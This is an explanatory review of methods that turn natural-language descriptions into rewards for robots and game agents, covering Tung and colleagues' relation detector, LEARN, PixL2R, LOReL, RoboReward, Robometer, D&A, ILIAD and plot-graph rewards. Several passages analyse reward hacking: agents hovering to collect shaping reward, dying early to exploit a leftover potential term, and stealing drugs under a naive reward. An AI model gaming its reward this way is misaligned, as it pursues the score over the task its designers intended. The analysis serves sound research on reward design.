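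The preprint and the published conference paper both print the formula the wrong way round. Tung and colleagues define S as a score for how well the image matches the sentence, and the labels on their diagram require the start frame to score lower than the end frame. The printed formula would be correct if S measured distance from the goal, where lower means closer. The mistake was almost certainly only in the printed formula, since a detector trained with it should have done worse than guessing, and theirs did much better.

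Another weakness of the corrected loss is that it doesn't require any gap between the scores, so it falls to zero even if every image gets the same score. Many losses of this type include a margin, for example max(0, 0.5 + S(m) − S(k)), which requires the end frame to score at least 0.5 higher. Training the threshold may make up for the missing margin, because it requires a reward of 1 for end frames and 0 for start frames. Tung and colleagues do not say whether this training also adjusts the relation module.

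### Hard negative examples

A hard negative is a wrong example that is easy to mistake for a right one. Narrated videos provide many of these because teachers often move the same two objects several times in a row. Suppose the can starts to the right of the book (frame A). The teacher moves it to the left of the book (frame B), then puts it on top (frame C), describing each result. Frame B is the end of one demonstration and the start of the next, so it has a different label for each sentence:

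| Frame | Position of the can | "The coke can is on the left of the book" | "The coke can is on top of the book" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right of the book | 0 | not used |
| B | Left of the book | 1 | 0 |
| C | On top of the book | not used | 1 |

Ordinary photographs are less useful for this because people tend to photograph things in typical arrangements. For example, if most pictures of an orange and a bowl show the orange in the bowl, a network can get good results by associating the words "orange" and "bowl" with "in". The relation module could learn this association even though it receives no colour or texture information, because v is an average over the whole sentence, including the nouns. In the narrated videos, the same orange and bowl appear in several arrangements, so the nouns don't help predict the relation.

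Comparing frames does not by itself force the module to use the relationship words. The module could satisfy both demonstrations above by scoring A lowest and C highest, whatever the sentence. The threshold training prevents this because frame B must receive 1 with one sentence and 0 with the other. A teacher could also prevent it by sometimes moving the can from the top of the book back to the left.

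Tung and colleagues cite psychologists who found that people tend to demonstrate related or opposite ideas one after another. If so, teachers provide these examples without extra effort. But a teacher who tidied ten different objects into ten different boxes would provide far fewer of them, however clearly they spoke. How useful a narration is to this system therefore depends on the order of the demonstrations as well as the wording.

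### How well the detector worked

Tung and colleagues tested four relationships (in, behind, left and right) but not "on top of". For each of the four, they generated 100 images in a simulator, half of which matched the sentence. A rule in the simulator supplied the correct answers.

They compared three detectors. The first was Hu and colleagues' model, trained only on Visual Genome photographs. The second had extra training on photographs, with randomly chosen negative examples. The third had extra training on the narrated videos, with hard negatives.

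| Detector | In | Behind | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 89% | 43% | 35% | 35% | 51% |
| Extra photographs, random negatives | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Narrated videos, hard negatives | 95% | 96% | 88% | 88% | 92% |

About ten minutes of narrated video raised the average accuracy from 51% to 92%, even though the training videos showed real objects and the test images came from a simulator. The design probably helped with this transfer, since the relation module receives only boxes and words.

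The detector trained only on photographs scored 35% on left and right, which is worse than chance. With 100 images, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so this result is unlikely to be bad luck. The network seems to have learned something systematically wrong for these images, and Tung and colleagues do not investigate what it was.

The comparison with random negatives is harder to interpret. A detector that gives the same answer to every image scores exactly 50% on a balanced test, so the one trained with random negatives may not have learned to distinguish the arrangements at all. It also learned from photographs, whereas the best detector learned from videos and hard negatives. To measure the effect of hard negatives alone, the researchers would have needed to train another detector on the same videos with random negatives.

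Tung and colleagues also had the detectors rank 75 images of an orange and a bowl. The top five images for each sentence contained fewer mistakes after training on the videos. The detector trained on videos also put more weight on informative words such as "left" in new sentences about an apple and a cup. These results are illustrations, not measurements, but they fit the idea that training on the videos made the network rely less on the nouns.

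### Why a reward of 0 or 1 was not enough

The arm learned to put an object into a container in the Bullet physics simulator. Each attempt began with the object in the gripper, 20 centimetres above the table. The container was about 5 centimetres across and stood at a random angle somewhere in a 15 by 40 centimetre area. The arm made five moves, each forward, backward, left or right, and then the gripper dropped the object.

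The agent learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward for each possible move. During training, the arm made either the move with the highest estimate or a random move to try something new. At the start, 80% of its moves were random.

A sparse reward is hard to earn by chance even in a task this small. Suppose the container is three steps right and two forward, and the object has to end up exactly above it. Only 10 of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible five-move sequences would get it there, so a random attempt would succeed about 1% of the time. If the container were one step right and one forward, 2 of the 16 two-move sequences would reach it, or 12.5%.

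In their experiments, Tung and colleagues could not train successful policies for attempts longer than two moves, even when the simulator supplied perfect rewards of 0 or 1. The sparse reward caused this failure, not a misunderstanding of the sentence.

They solved this by using the detector to find a target. For "the coke can is on top of the book", the procedure would be:

1. Fetch 3D models of a can and a book from online collections and load them into the simulator.
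2. Place the models in many different physically possible arrangements, and make an image of each.
3. Score every image with the relation module, and keep the arrangement with the highest score.
4. During training, give the agent extra reward for bringing the objects closer to their positions in that arrangement.

Suppose the module gives a score of 0.3 to a can beside the book, 0.9 to a can balanced on the book's edge and 1.8 to a can in the middle of the cover. The system keeps the last position as its target. If the can is 20 centimetres from the target, a move that brings it to 15 centimetres earns more reward than a move that takes it to 25, so the agent can learn from failed attempts.

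Tung and colleagues do not show that this bonus has the form that provably preserves the best policy, but the fixed number of moves stops the arm from collecting it forever by hovering. The bigger risk is that the target and the final reward come from the same relation module. If the module gives its highest score to a can hidden behind the book, both parts of the reward will lead the arm to the wrong place. Picking the highest-scoring of many arrangements also makes it more likely that the system will find one the module scores too highly.

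### Object positions instead of whole images

Tung and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. One received the whole camera image, reduced to 72 by 72 pixels. The other received only the positions and sizes of the two boxes, along with which box was the subject of the sentence and which was the object. This second policy needed no 3D information after training.

With the boxes, the agent has much less to learn. A policy that works from images has to learn which pixels belong to the orange and which to the bowl, and it may fail if the bowl is a different colour. If the small image covered the full 40 centimetres in which the container could stand, the container would be only about nine pixels wide. Tung and colleagues attribute much of the image-based policy's poor performance to this low resolution.

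They trained each kind of policy twice, once with the correct final reward and target from the simulator and once with a final reward and target from the learned detector. They then tested the policies with familiar objects in new positions and with new objects.

| Policy input | Source of reward | Familiar objects, new positions | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object boxes | Simulator | 96% | 78% |
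| Object boxes | Learned detector | 88% | 50% |
| Whole image | Simulator | 71% | 27% |
| Whole image | Learned detector | 71% | 40% |

The policy that used boxes did better in every comparison. It put familiar objects in the container 88% of the time with the learned reward, close to the 96% it reached with perfect rewards. A few minutes of narrated video were therefore enough to replace a hand-written reward for this task, though the policy succeeded slightly less often.

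Success fell much more for new objects, from 78% to 50%. This is surprising, because the agent no longer uses the reward once it has finished training. Errors in the reward must have affected what the policy learned in a way that mattered more for objects of a different shape or size. Tung and colleagues do not explain why, or why the image-based policy did better on new objects with the learned reward (40%) than with the perfect one (27%). That difference may be chance, since they do not give the number of test attempts or repeat the training to show how much the results vary.

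In a test where half the images showed success, the detector was 95% accurate at judging whether the orange was in the bowl. But an agent that has just started training almost always fails. If 10 of its first 1,000 attempts succeed, and the detector misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures, the detector will reward 9 or 10 real successes and about 50 failures, so roughly five out of six rewards would be mistakes. The distance bonus probably helped the agent get past this stage, because it raises the share of attempts that really succeed.

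### What the experiments did not test

The arm learned only to put things in containers. It never had to put a can on a book, for example, and it did not learn to pick anything up, control its height or decide when to let go. Tung and colleagues say their agents can carry out new behaviours by combining familiar words in new ways, but the policy results support this only for new objects and positions. All policy training took place in simulation.

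They also say that narrated demonstrations need less data than silent ones. Their experiments do not test this, because every baseline for the detector learned from photographs. A fair test would compare the system with one that learned from the same videos without sound. That system could still detect differences between the start and end of a task, but it would have to work out which ones mattered.

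The effect of the narration's quality is also unknown. Tung and colleagues do not compare good narrators with poor ones or say how many teachers took part. Their teachers spoke carefully, and the researchers corrected the transcripts. The experiments included no vague sentences such as "now this goes here", which would give the parser no objects to find.

A more detailed description would not necessarily help either. The detector takes only two objects and one relationship, and it evaluates a single image, so it cannot use anything a teacher says about how to move. It might score "the mug is away from the laptop" at the end of a task, but it would not detect that the mug had passed over the keyboard on the way.

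### What later work changed

Members of the same group soon tried to solve the problem of depth. In *Embodied Language Grounding with 3D Visual Feature Representations*, Prabhudesai, Tung and colleagues (2019) built a model that converts an image into a 3D map of the scene and then predicts where an object should go. The reward depends on the distance to that point, so the method doesn't require scoring many possible arrangements.

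They compared it with a flat-image detector based on the one by Hu and colleagues, using phrases such as "the blue sphere behind the yellow cube". They measured F1 score, which is lowered by both missed objects and false detections and is 1 for a perfect result. From familiar camera angles, the 3D model scored 0.87 and the flat detector 0.70. From new angles, they scored 0.79 and 0.25. Some of the flat detector's drop came from failing to find the objects, but even with the correct boxes supplied, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.64. The relation module in the 2018 system also works from flat boxes, so it would probably have trouble if the camera moved.

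Prabhudesai and colleagues then had a simulated arm place a cube in relation to a bowl, making five attempts at each of seven phrases. It succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts with 3D targets and 11 of 35 with targets in the flat image. Distances in an image are a poor guide because moving an object directly away from the camera may shift it by only a few pixels. This is evidence against flat targets in general, but not against the 2018 shaping method, which already measured distance in 3D. The new model also needed more supervision, including the 3D position of every object during training, and its sentences came from a program rather than a person's narration.

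Other researchers have extended the idea that an agent should score higher as a task goes on. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), many methods now learn from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames are closer to the goal. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) combines ranking frames by their order with testing whether the video matches the words. It trained policies faster on average than five earlier reward models, and its rewards rose more smoothly during successful attempts than those of the two strongest alternatives.

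Ranking every frame gives the agent more guidance than comparing only the start and the end, but it relies on the stronger assumption that each frame is closer to the goal than the one before. A teacher who moves a vase aside before picking up the can makes progress without bringing the can closer to the book. Tung and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the middle of the demonstration.

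*Video-Language Critic* also judges the whole video instead of a single image. Zhang and colleagues point out that situations that look alike can mean different things depending on what happened before. For instance, an image of a can touching a book does not show whether the arm placed the can there or whether it knocked over a glass on the way.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of negative example that closely resemble those in the narrated videos. They cut successful robot videos off before the task is finished, and they pair complete videos with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure at "clean the pot on the stove". The 2018 system took these examples from what the teacher did next, whereas Lee and colleagues have language models invent and check the alternative instructions. They trained their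 models on about 45,000 examples, each with a score from 1 to 5.

The invented failures made the smaller of their two models more accurate. Its average error on their test was 0.845 points with both kinds of negative example, 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 without either. However, much of the test consisted of examples made in the same way and then checked by people. On a separate set of robot attempts scored by human judges, the three versions were almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.806, 0.813 and 0.797. All three had trained on similar attempts, so this result suggests only that invented failures add little when real failures of the right kind are available.

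Lee and colleagues also found that a learned reward for progress trained simulated robots better than a learned reward of 0 or 1. A correct reward of 0 or 1 worked well, although it had failed in the 2018 experiments for attempts longer than two moves. Lee's robots probably succeeded often enough to learn from a sparse reward because they started with a policy trained on demonstrations, while the arm in the 2018 study started untrained.

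They then tested their larger model on a real robot arm, which had to put a toy monkey on a towel and pull out a drawer. The model gave one score at the end of each attempt. Training with this reward raised success from 5% to 50% on the monkey task and from 10% to 80% on the drawer task. When a person gave the rewards instead, the robot reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the robot trained with human rewards succeeded five more times on the monkey task and two more times on the drawer task, and the drawer difference could easily be chance.

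## Networks that score behaviour against a description

Tung and colleagues' detector checks how two objects are arranged in a single image, so it could not evaluate a sentence such as "jump over the skull while going to the left". Other researchers have trained networks on pairs of behaviours and descriptions to detect whether the two match. They then reward an agent when its behaviour matches a given sentence.

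Goyal and colleagues built an early system of this kind, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), from their Atari clips and the sentences crowd workers wrote about them, which were mostly orders.

### How LEARN turns a sentence into a reward

LEARN summarises a stretch of play as an action-frequency vector, which lists the fraction of time steps in which the player took each of 18 possible actions, such as "left" or "jump while going left". If a player goes left for six steps and down for four, the vector contains 0.6 for left, 0.4 for down and 0 for everything else. LEARN receives no picture of the game.

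A positive training example pairs the vector from a random stretch of a clip with the sentence a worker wrote for that clip. Goyal and colleagues made negative examples by pairing a real vector with a sentence from elsewhere in the data, or a real sentence with a random vector. Some of these negatives were probably mislabelled, since an instruction like "go left" often fits more than one clip. The researchers trained the network on 160,000 pairs and checked it on 40,000 more from other rooms of the game.

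For each pair, the network outputs the probability that the vector and sentence are related and the probability that they are unrelated. When an agent practises a task, the sentence stays the same and the vector covers everything the agent has done since the attempt began. The difference between the two probabilities is the potential,

Φ = p(related) − p(unrelated),

which runs from −1 to 1. The language reward for each step is the discounted change in the potential:

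reward = γΦ(after the step) − Φ(before the step).

Suppose the sentence is "climb down the ladder" and the network gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the potential, which is the difference between them, is 0.2. When the agent goes down, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the potential rises to 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the reward is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.394. If the next step takes the potential back to 0.2, the reward is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.402. The agent therefore gains nothing by going back and forth.

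A jump this large is likely only near the start of an attempt. After 200 steps, one more action changes each fraction by no more than about 0.005, so the potential usually changes slowly.

### Why this reward leaves the best policy unchanged

LEARN's reward has the same form as the safe shaping for the cup task at the beginning. The proof that it is safe comes from adding up the rewards. Let Φ₀ be the potential at the start and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on the potential after each step. Over T steps, the discounted language rewards add up to

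(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀,

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the attempt goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero and only −Φ₀ remains. Every policy starts from the same situation, so the language reward changes every policy's total by the same amount. If one policy earns 0.8 from the task and another earns 0.5, a starting potential of 0.2 turns these totals into 0.6 and 0.3, and the first policy is still better.

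The 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues covers potentials that depend on the current state, but LEARN's potential depends on the agent's past actions. Goyal and colleagues therefore add a count of each action to the state, so that the theorem applies. The counts don't affect how the game responds to actions, so a policy that was optimal in the original problem is still optimal in the enlarged one.

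The proof in the paper does not discuss what happens when an attempt ends. If an attempt stops after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ_T may not be close to zero. Suppose one policy reaches the goal after 200 steps and another dies after 10, both with a final potential of 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the first policy earns about 0.14 for the goal and 0.08 from the leftover term. The second earns 0.54 from the leftover term alone, so the agent would do better by dying early. Setting the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends removes this term and restores the guarantee.

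The guarantee is useful only if the agent also receives a true task reward. Without one, the language rewards give every policy the same total, −Φ₀, so every policy is optimal. In LEARN's experiments, the task reward came from a hand-written rule that gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The description could speed up learning but did not define the task. LEARN therefore does not solve the problem of learning what a teacher wants from their words alone.

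Rewarding the agent with the potential itself at each step, instead of the change in potential, would make the words part of the goal. It would also bring back the hovering problem, because the agent could collect more reward by keeping the potential high forever than by finishing the task.

### Results in Montezuma's Revenge

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks in which an agent had to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal. They recorded a reference route for each task and asked crowd workers for three descriptions of it. The agent received a description but not the route. For each task, the researchers trained ten agents with each description and ten with only the task reward.

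After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents without it. The paper reports this as a 60% improvement, but these figures work out to 69%. Agents with the language reward reached 903 completions after about 358,000 steps, 28% sooner than agents without it.

These averages probably depend heavily on the easier tasks, because the number of successes varied enormously between tasks. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Agents with the language reward learned significantly faster in 11 tasks and significantly slower in one, with no significant difference in the other three. Their gains also depended on which worker's sentence they received.

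The policies were often better at the end of training too. When the researchers stopped training and let each agent play on, those trained with the language reward succeeded significantly more often in 8 tasks and did significantly worse in none. The shaping theorem does not predict this advantage, because it applies only to the best possible policy and not to the one an agent finds in 500,000 steps.

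### What action frequencies leave out

Action frequencies do not record order. An agent that goes left for six steps and then down for four has the same action-frequency vector as one that goes down for four and then left for six, even if the second agent walks off a ledge. The vector therefore cannot show whether an agent followed "go left and then climb down" or "climb down and then go left".

The vector contains no information about objects either, so an agent that jumps over a skull gets the same score as one that jumps on the spot if their other actions match. LEARN also can't use "go towards the ladder" properly, because the right direction depends on where the ladder is.

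The method worked anyway, partly because it discouraged irrelevant actions. For "climb down the ladder", the network's prediction barely correlated with how often the agent went down (0.07), but it correlated negatively with how often the agent took each of the other seven common actions (between −0.55 and −0.61).

Goyal and colleagues suggest that objects mattered little because a player can interact with most of them in only one way, such as climbing a ladder or avoiding a skull. This wouldn't be true in a kitchen, where the same movement could lift a cup or a knife.

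### PixL2R and camera images

A robot arm moves continuously, so there is no short list of actions to count. For PixL2R, Goyal and colleagues therefore replaced the action frequencies with video from three simulated cameras. One part of the network processes the images in order, another processes the sentence, and a final part combines the two into a score between −1 and 1. The agent's reward is again the discounted change in potential, with this score as the potential.

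The researchers chose negative examples that the network could identify only from what the arm was doing. When the arm pressed a button in a scene that also contained a tap, they paired the video with a description of turning the tap. A randomly chosen description would often have mentioned an object missing from the scene, so the network could have rejected it just by checking whether the object was there.

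The network also has to score unfinished attempts. An arm that has moved for half a second might be heading for either object, so a firm yes or no would be a guess. The training target is therefore 1 for a complete video that matches the sentence and −1 for a complete video that doesn't, with partial videos in between. For example, the target for the first 40% of a video is 0.4 if the sentence matches and −0.4 if it doesn't.

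The test used the same 13 tasks as the training data, but with new scenes and sentences. The researchers trained agents in 39 scenes and kept the 16 in which Meta-World's hand-written dense reward worked significantly better than a sparse one. The tasks in these scenes were hard enough for extra guidance to matter but easy enough to learn, so the results do not show how much language helps in general.

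In these 16 scenes, adding the language reward to the sparse reward significantly improved learning (p = 0.007). More surprisingly, it also improved on the dense reward, raising the average number of successes from 79.4 to 126.9 (p = 0.034). The researchers suggest that Meta-World's designers had not found the best settings for their rewards.

They then removed parts of the system to find out what mattered:

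| Reward | Average successes | p-value against dense reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward alone | 79.4 | – |
| Dense reward and full PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| PixL2R with only the latest image | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| PixL2R without word order | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| PixL2R without image order | 78.4 | 0.960 |
| PixL2R with one camera | 100.4 | 0.379 |
| PixL2R trained with yes-or-no labels | 102.0 | 0.638 |

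Shuffling the images removed the whole benefit, because unordered images do not show which way the arm is moving. The latest image alone was enough, since it shows how far the task has progressed.

Word order made no useful difference because the descriptions were so simple that the words "green", "button" and "push" identify the task in any order. This would not hold for Tung and colleagues' narrations, where swapping the two objects changes the goal.

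### LOReL and goals defined by the sentence

LEARN and PixL2R both relied on a separate task reward. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) removed that reward and used the instruction to define the goal. Its system, LOReL, compares the first image of an attempt with the current one and estimates the probability that the change between them completes the instruction.

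The training data started as 3,000 recordings of a real robot arm practising at a desk with drawers and a cabinet. Many of the attempts had failed. For each recording, crowd workers wrote two sentences describing what the robot was doing, worded as commands. Because they described what actually happened, failed attempts were still useful for training. For example, a failed attempt to open a drawer that ends with the gripper on the handle is a correct example of "touch the drawer handle".

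The researchers made positive examples by pairing the worker's sentence with one image from near the start of a recording and one from near the end. For negative examples, they used images from recordings with other sentences, or swapped the order of the two images, so that a drawer going from open to closed counts as a failure at "open the drawer".

LOReL's robot used this reward to plan its movements rather than to learn a policy. A second network learned to predict what the cameras would show after a sequence of movements. The robot compared the predicted results of many possible sequences and carried out the one that scored highest.

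The robot succeeded in 66% of trials, with ten trials of each of five tasks. Without the swapped images, success fell to 36%. The loss came entirely from the tasks that involved moving an object. Success fell from 90% to 30% for opening the left drawer, from 40% to 0% for opening the right drawer and from 50% to 0% for moving a stapler. Success at reaching for a marker or the cabinet did not change.

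LOReL also handled unfamiliar wording fairly well because it used a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. In simulation, it succeeded 56% of the time with the original commands and 46% of the time with commands that nine volunteers had creatively rephrased. A variant that learned language only from the robot data succeeded 40% and 21% of the time, respectively.

Like Tung and colleagues' detector, LOReL cannot judge how a movement was made. Nair and colleagues give the example of "close the drawer slowly".

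### Reward models for many robots

LEARN, PixL2R and LOReL each worked in one setting. More recent projects aim to build a single reward model that can score many robots on many tasks. Most start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on robot videos paired with instructions.

Models from 2025 include VLAC, ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine. VLAC compares two images to estimate whether one shows more progress than the other. ReWiND reverses videos of successful attempts to imitate a robot undoing its work. Robo-Dopamine normally takes an image of the goal as well as the instruction, and compares the scene with that image.

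RoboReward, the January 2026 model that learned from shortened videos and swapped instructions, came with a test of 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. People checked every score in the test, and its tasks did not appear in the training data. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.665 points on the five-point scale. Lee and colleagues compared it with 21 other models, including GPT-5 mini (average error 0.691), GPT-5 (0.811) and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (0.906).

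These differences affected how well robots learned. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a real arm succeeded 10% of the time at moving a toy monkey and 45% of the time at the drawer task, compared with 50% and 80% with rewards from RoboReward. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy correlated strongly with the success of the policy trained on it (r = 0.83), though this result covers only three tasks.

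Two months later, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presented a model trained on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. The recordings included many failed attempts, which are hard to label. A successful attempt can easily be labelled half finished at its midpoint, but it is much less clear what number to give an arm that picks up a cup, drops it and tries again.

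Robometer avoids the problem by learning from comparisons as well as numbers. During training, it receives two videos and an instruction, and predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. The pairs include a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks, and a video and a version of it that runs partly backwards. None of these pairs requires a person to score the failure.

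Liang and colleagues tested reward models on 976 new recordings from three universities. They measured how well each model's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task. On this measure, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

| Reward model | Training on robot videos | Agreement with the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | None | 0.13 |
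| GVL | None | 0.19 |
| VLAC | 300,000 recordings | 0.08 |
| Robo-Dopamine, without a goal image | 100,000 recordings | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, larger model | RoboReward data | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | RoboReward data | 0.50 |
| Robometer | RoboReward data | 0.55 |
| ReWiND | Robometer data | 0.01 |
| Robometer | Robometer data | 0.64 |

TOPReward and GVL use ordinary vision-language models without further training. TOPReward asks the model whether a video shows the task being completed and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. GVL shuffles the video's frames and asks the model how far along the task is in each one.

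Robometer's training method gave it a small advantage over RoboReward on the same data, and its larger collection of recordings increased that advantage. Data alone was not enough, because ReWiND's much smaller network, which did not start from a vision-language model, learned from the same million recordings and its ordering was no better than chance.

Comparisons were especially valuable. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only to predict progress, its agreement with the correct order was 0.31. Adding comparisons that excluded failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and including the failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

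The version trained only on progress still got 0.93 on a more common test, which checks whether the model's score rises steadily during a successful video. A score based only on elapsed time would get 1 on this test without using any images. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out in their survey that a smooth and plausible reward curve can still be wrong if the model ignores the instruction. They recommend pairing the same video with different instructions to check that the score changes.

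A reward model that doesn't account for the instruction can train a robot to do the wrong task. In one experiment on a real robot arm, RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Training with its rewards raised success from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer's raised it to 85% in under 45 minutes. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70% and RoboReward produced no improvement. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

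### Describing the video before scoring it

Using an ordinary vision-language model would avoid the need to collect robot data, but these models tend to score a robot as if it had done what it was told. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a short program that gave more reward when consecutive images differed more, so any movement would have earned a reward.

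The method, D&A (Describe and Assess), has two steps. The model first describes the video without seeing the instruction. It then receives the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that standard. The description is more trustworthy because the model doesn't know the task's purpose when writing it, although not knowing the purpose weakened the crowd workers' descriptions.

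A description written without knowing the task may leave out the detail that matters. For example, "The robot moves a book" doesn't show whether the robot followed an instruction to move a particular title. The researchers therefore give the describing step a list of objects in the scene, both relevant and irrelevant. On Robometer's test, asking a model directly for scores gave an agreement of 0.486. Adding a success standard and a separate description lowered it to 0.457, and also adding the list of objects raised it to 0.626.

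A real robot arm had to put fruit in a bowl, but it kept picking up a toy ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training with D&A, which gave no reward for moving the cone, the arm succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which rewarded moving either object, it succeeded 5% of the time.

Memmel and colleagues also built their own test of 54 recordings of tasks that require close attention, such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. D&A scored 0.67 using Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward. RoboReward, Robometer and D&A each came first on the test its own developers introduced, so small differences between them deserve some caution. However, D&A with GPT-6 Astra came first on all three tests. On Robometer's test, D&A scored 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon.

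The researchers also used D&A to select the best parts of imperfect demonstrations. They divided 150 recordings of a robot fetching a book into short pieces, measured how much the score rose during each piece, and trained a policy on the top 35%. When this policy succeeded, it took 18.8 seconds on average, compared with 28.5 seconds for a policy trained on all the recordings.

These methods treat the score as a potential, as LEARN does, but have no separate task reward. The policy is rewarded only for the change in score at each step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the first one, so the policy learns to finish with a high score. In LEARN, the effect of a mistaken score would cancel out in the long run, but here the mistake becomes part of the goal.

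D&A's reward also cannot be more precise than its description. Memmel and colleagues say that exact distances and spatial relationships are hard to put into words. "The cup is near the edge of the table" could describe a cup that is safe or one about to fall.

### Learning from descriptions without a reward

Descriptions can also train an agent without a reward function. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) proposed ILIAD, a method in which the agent acts and the teacher describes what it just did.

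Suppose someone asks the agent to go down the hall and stop outside the bathroom, but it wanders into a room with a pool table. The teacher describes the route it took, without calling it a mistake or showing the right one: "Walk through the living room and turn left. Walk towards the pool table." The agent then learns to imitate its own route whenever it receives that description as a request. If it later has to walk through a living room on the way to somewhere else, it can already do part of the task.

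This resembles LOReL's use of failed attempts, but LOReL trains a network to score behaviour, while ILIAD trains the policy directly. ILIAD's agent has no score to maximise, so it can't exploit mistakes in one. However, the teacher must describe routes in the same kind of language that people use for requests, because a comment like "you went the wrong way" would give the agent nothing to imitate.

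Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of teaching an agent on two tasks. In one, the agent followed directions through realistic images of houses. In the other, it wrote a search pattern in code to edit words according to requests such as "replace all n with c".

| Task | Descriptions (ILIAD) | Correct actions to imitate | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way through a house | 31.9% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
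| Editing words | 89.0% | 93.0% | 0% |

Descriptions worked almost as well as showing the agent the correct actions, and much better than telling it only whether it had succeeded. Learning from descriptions could help people who can describe a task but can't control the robot or write code.

The teachers in these experiments were unusually helpful computer models trained on human-written requests. When the agent came close to the correct result, the simulated teacher usually returned a human-written request for exactly that task. A real person would often choose different words. The agent also needed a source of sensible behaviour to try at the start. Without it, success was close to zero on both tasks.

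ILIAD requires a new description after every attempt. To reach a 30% success rate in navigation, the agent needed about 406,000 descriptions, while imitation learning needed 45,000 demonstrations. If each description took 20 seconds, a person would have to talk for more than 2,200 hours. LEARN needed 6,870 sentences to train its network and then one sentence for each new task.

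## Rewards from accounts of several steps in order

Most of the reward models described so far judge one short sentence at a time. People explaining a longer task give a sequence of steps, and different people give different sequences. Three people who had fetched some medicine might describe it like this:

- "I saw the doctor, took out some cash and bought the medicine."
- "I went to the bank, then the doctor, then bought the medicine."
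- "I saw the doctor and picked up my medicine."

An agent trained to copy the first account exactly would lose reward for visiting the bank first, even though doing so is harmless. An agent trained on the third would have no reason to get any money. But the reward can't ignore order altogether, because the agent needs the money before it can make the purchase.

### Merging accounts into a plot graph

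Harrison and Riedl used a plot graph to deal with this in *Towards Learning From Stories* (2016). Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues had developed plot graphs in *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013), where a program learned the graphs from crowd workers' stories and used them to generate new stories.

A plot graph is written G = ⟨E, P, M⟩, where E is the set of events. P contains orderings x → y, meaning that x must happen before y, though not necessarily immediately before. M contains pairs of events that never occur in the same story, such as buying the strong drugs and buying the weak ones. Some events can be optional.

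In the example, the accounts disagree about whether the doctor or the bank comes first, so the graph leaves those two steps unordered. Both come before the purchase, and the graph records that order. The third speaker's omission does little harm as long as most of the others mention the money. If everyone leaves out the same step because it is too obvious to mention, merging their accounts can't restore it.

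The next step expands the graph into a trajectory tree, in which each path from the root to a leaf is one permitted sequence. The example gives two paths, one starting with the doctor and one with the bank. Harrison and Riedl add the agent's position in this tree to its state, so the reward can depend on what the agent has already done. This also prevents a version of the hovering problem, in which an agent rewarded for entering the bank could walk in and out forever. Entering the bank moves the agent to a new position in the tree, where entering again earns nothing.

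### Why an agent would steal the drugs

Harrison and Riedl tested the method in Pharmacy World, a grid containing a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring drugs home, preferably strong ones, which require money and a prescription, while weak drugs require only money. An examination at the clinic or the doctor's office provides the prescription but fails a quarter of the time. The agent can also simply take what it needs.

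Each new event in the tree gives a base reward of 10, multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event. An event in 80% of stories gives 8. Any other state gives a reward of −1. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1), so this penalty, not discounting, makes shorter routes better.

Suppose stealing the drugs takes 10 steps and buying them takes 25, of which 8 are story events worth 70 in total. Compare the story reward with a simpler one that gives 100 for bringing the drugs home and takes away 1 for every step:

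| Route | Reward for the drugs alone | Reward from the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | 100 − 10 = 90 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Buy | 100 − 25 = 75 | 70 − 17 = 53 |

The agent steals under the simpler reward because stealing is quicker. Under the story reward, an agent that steals earns only the 10 for leaving the house, because no path has going straight to the pharmacy as its next event.

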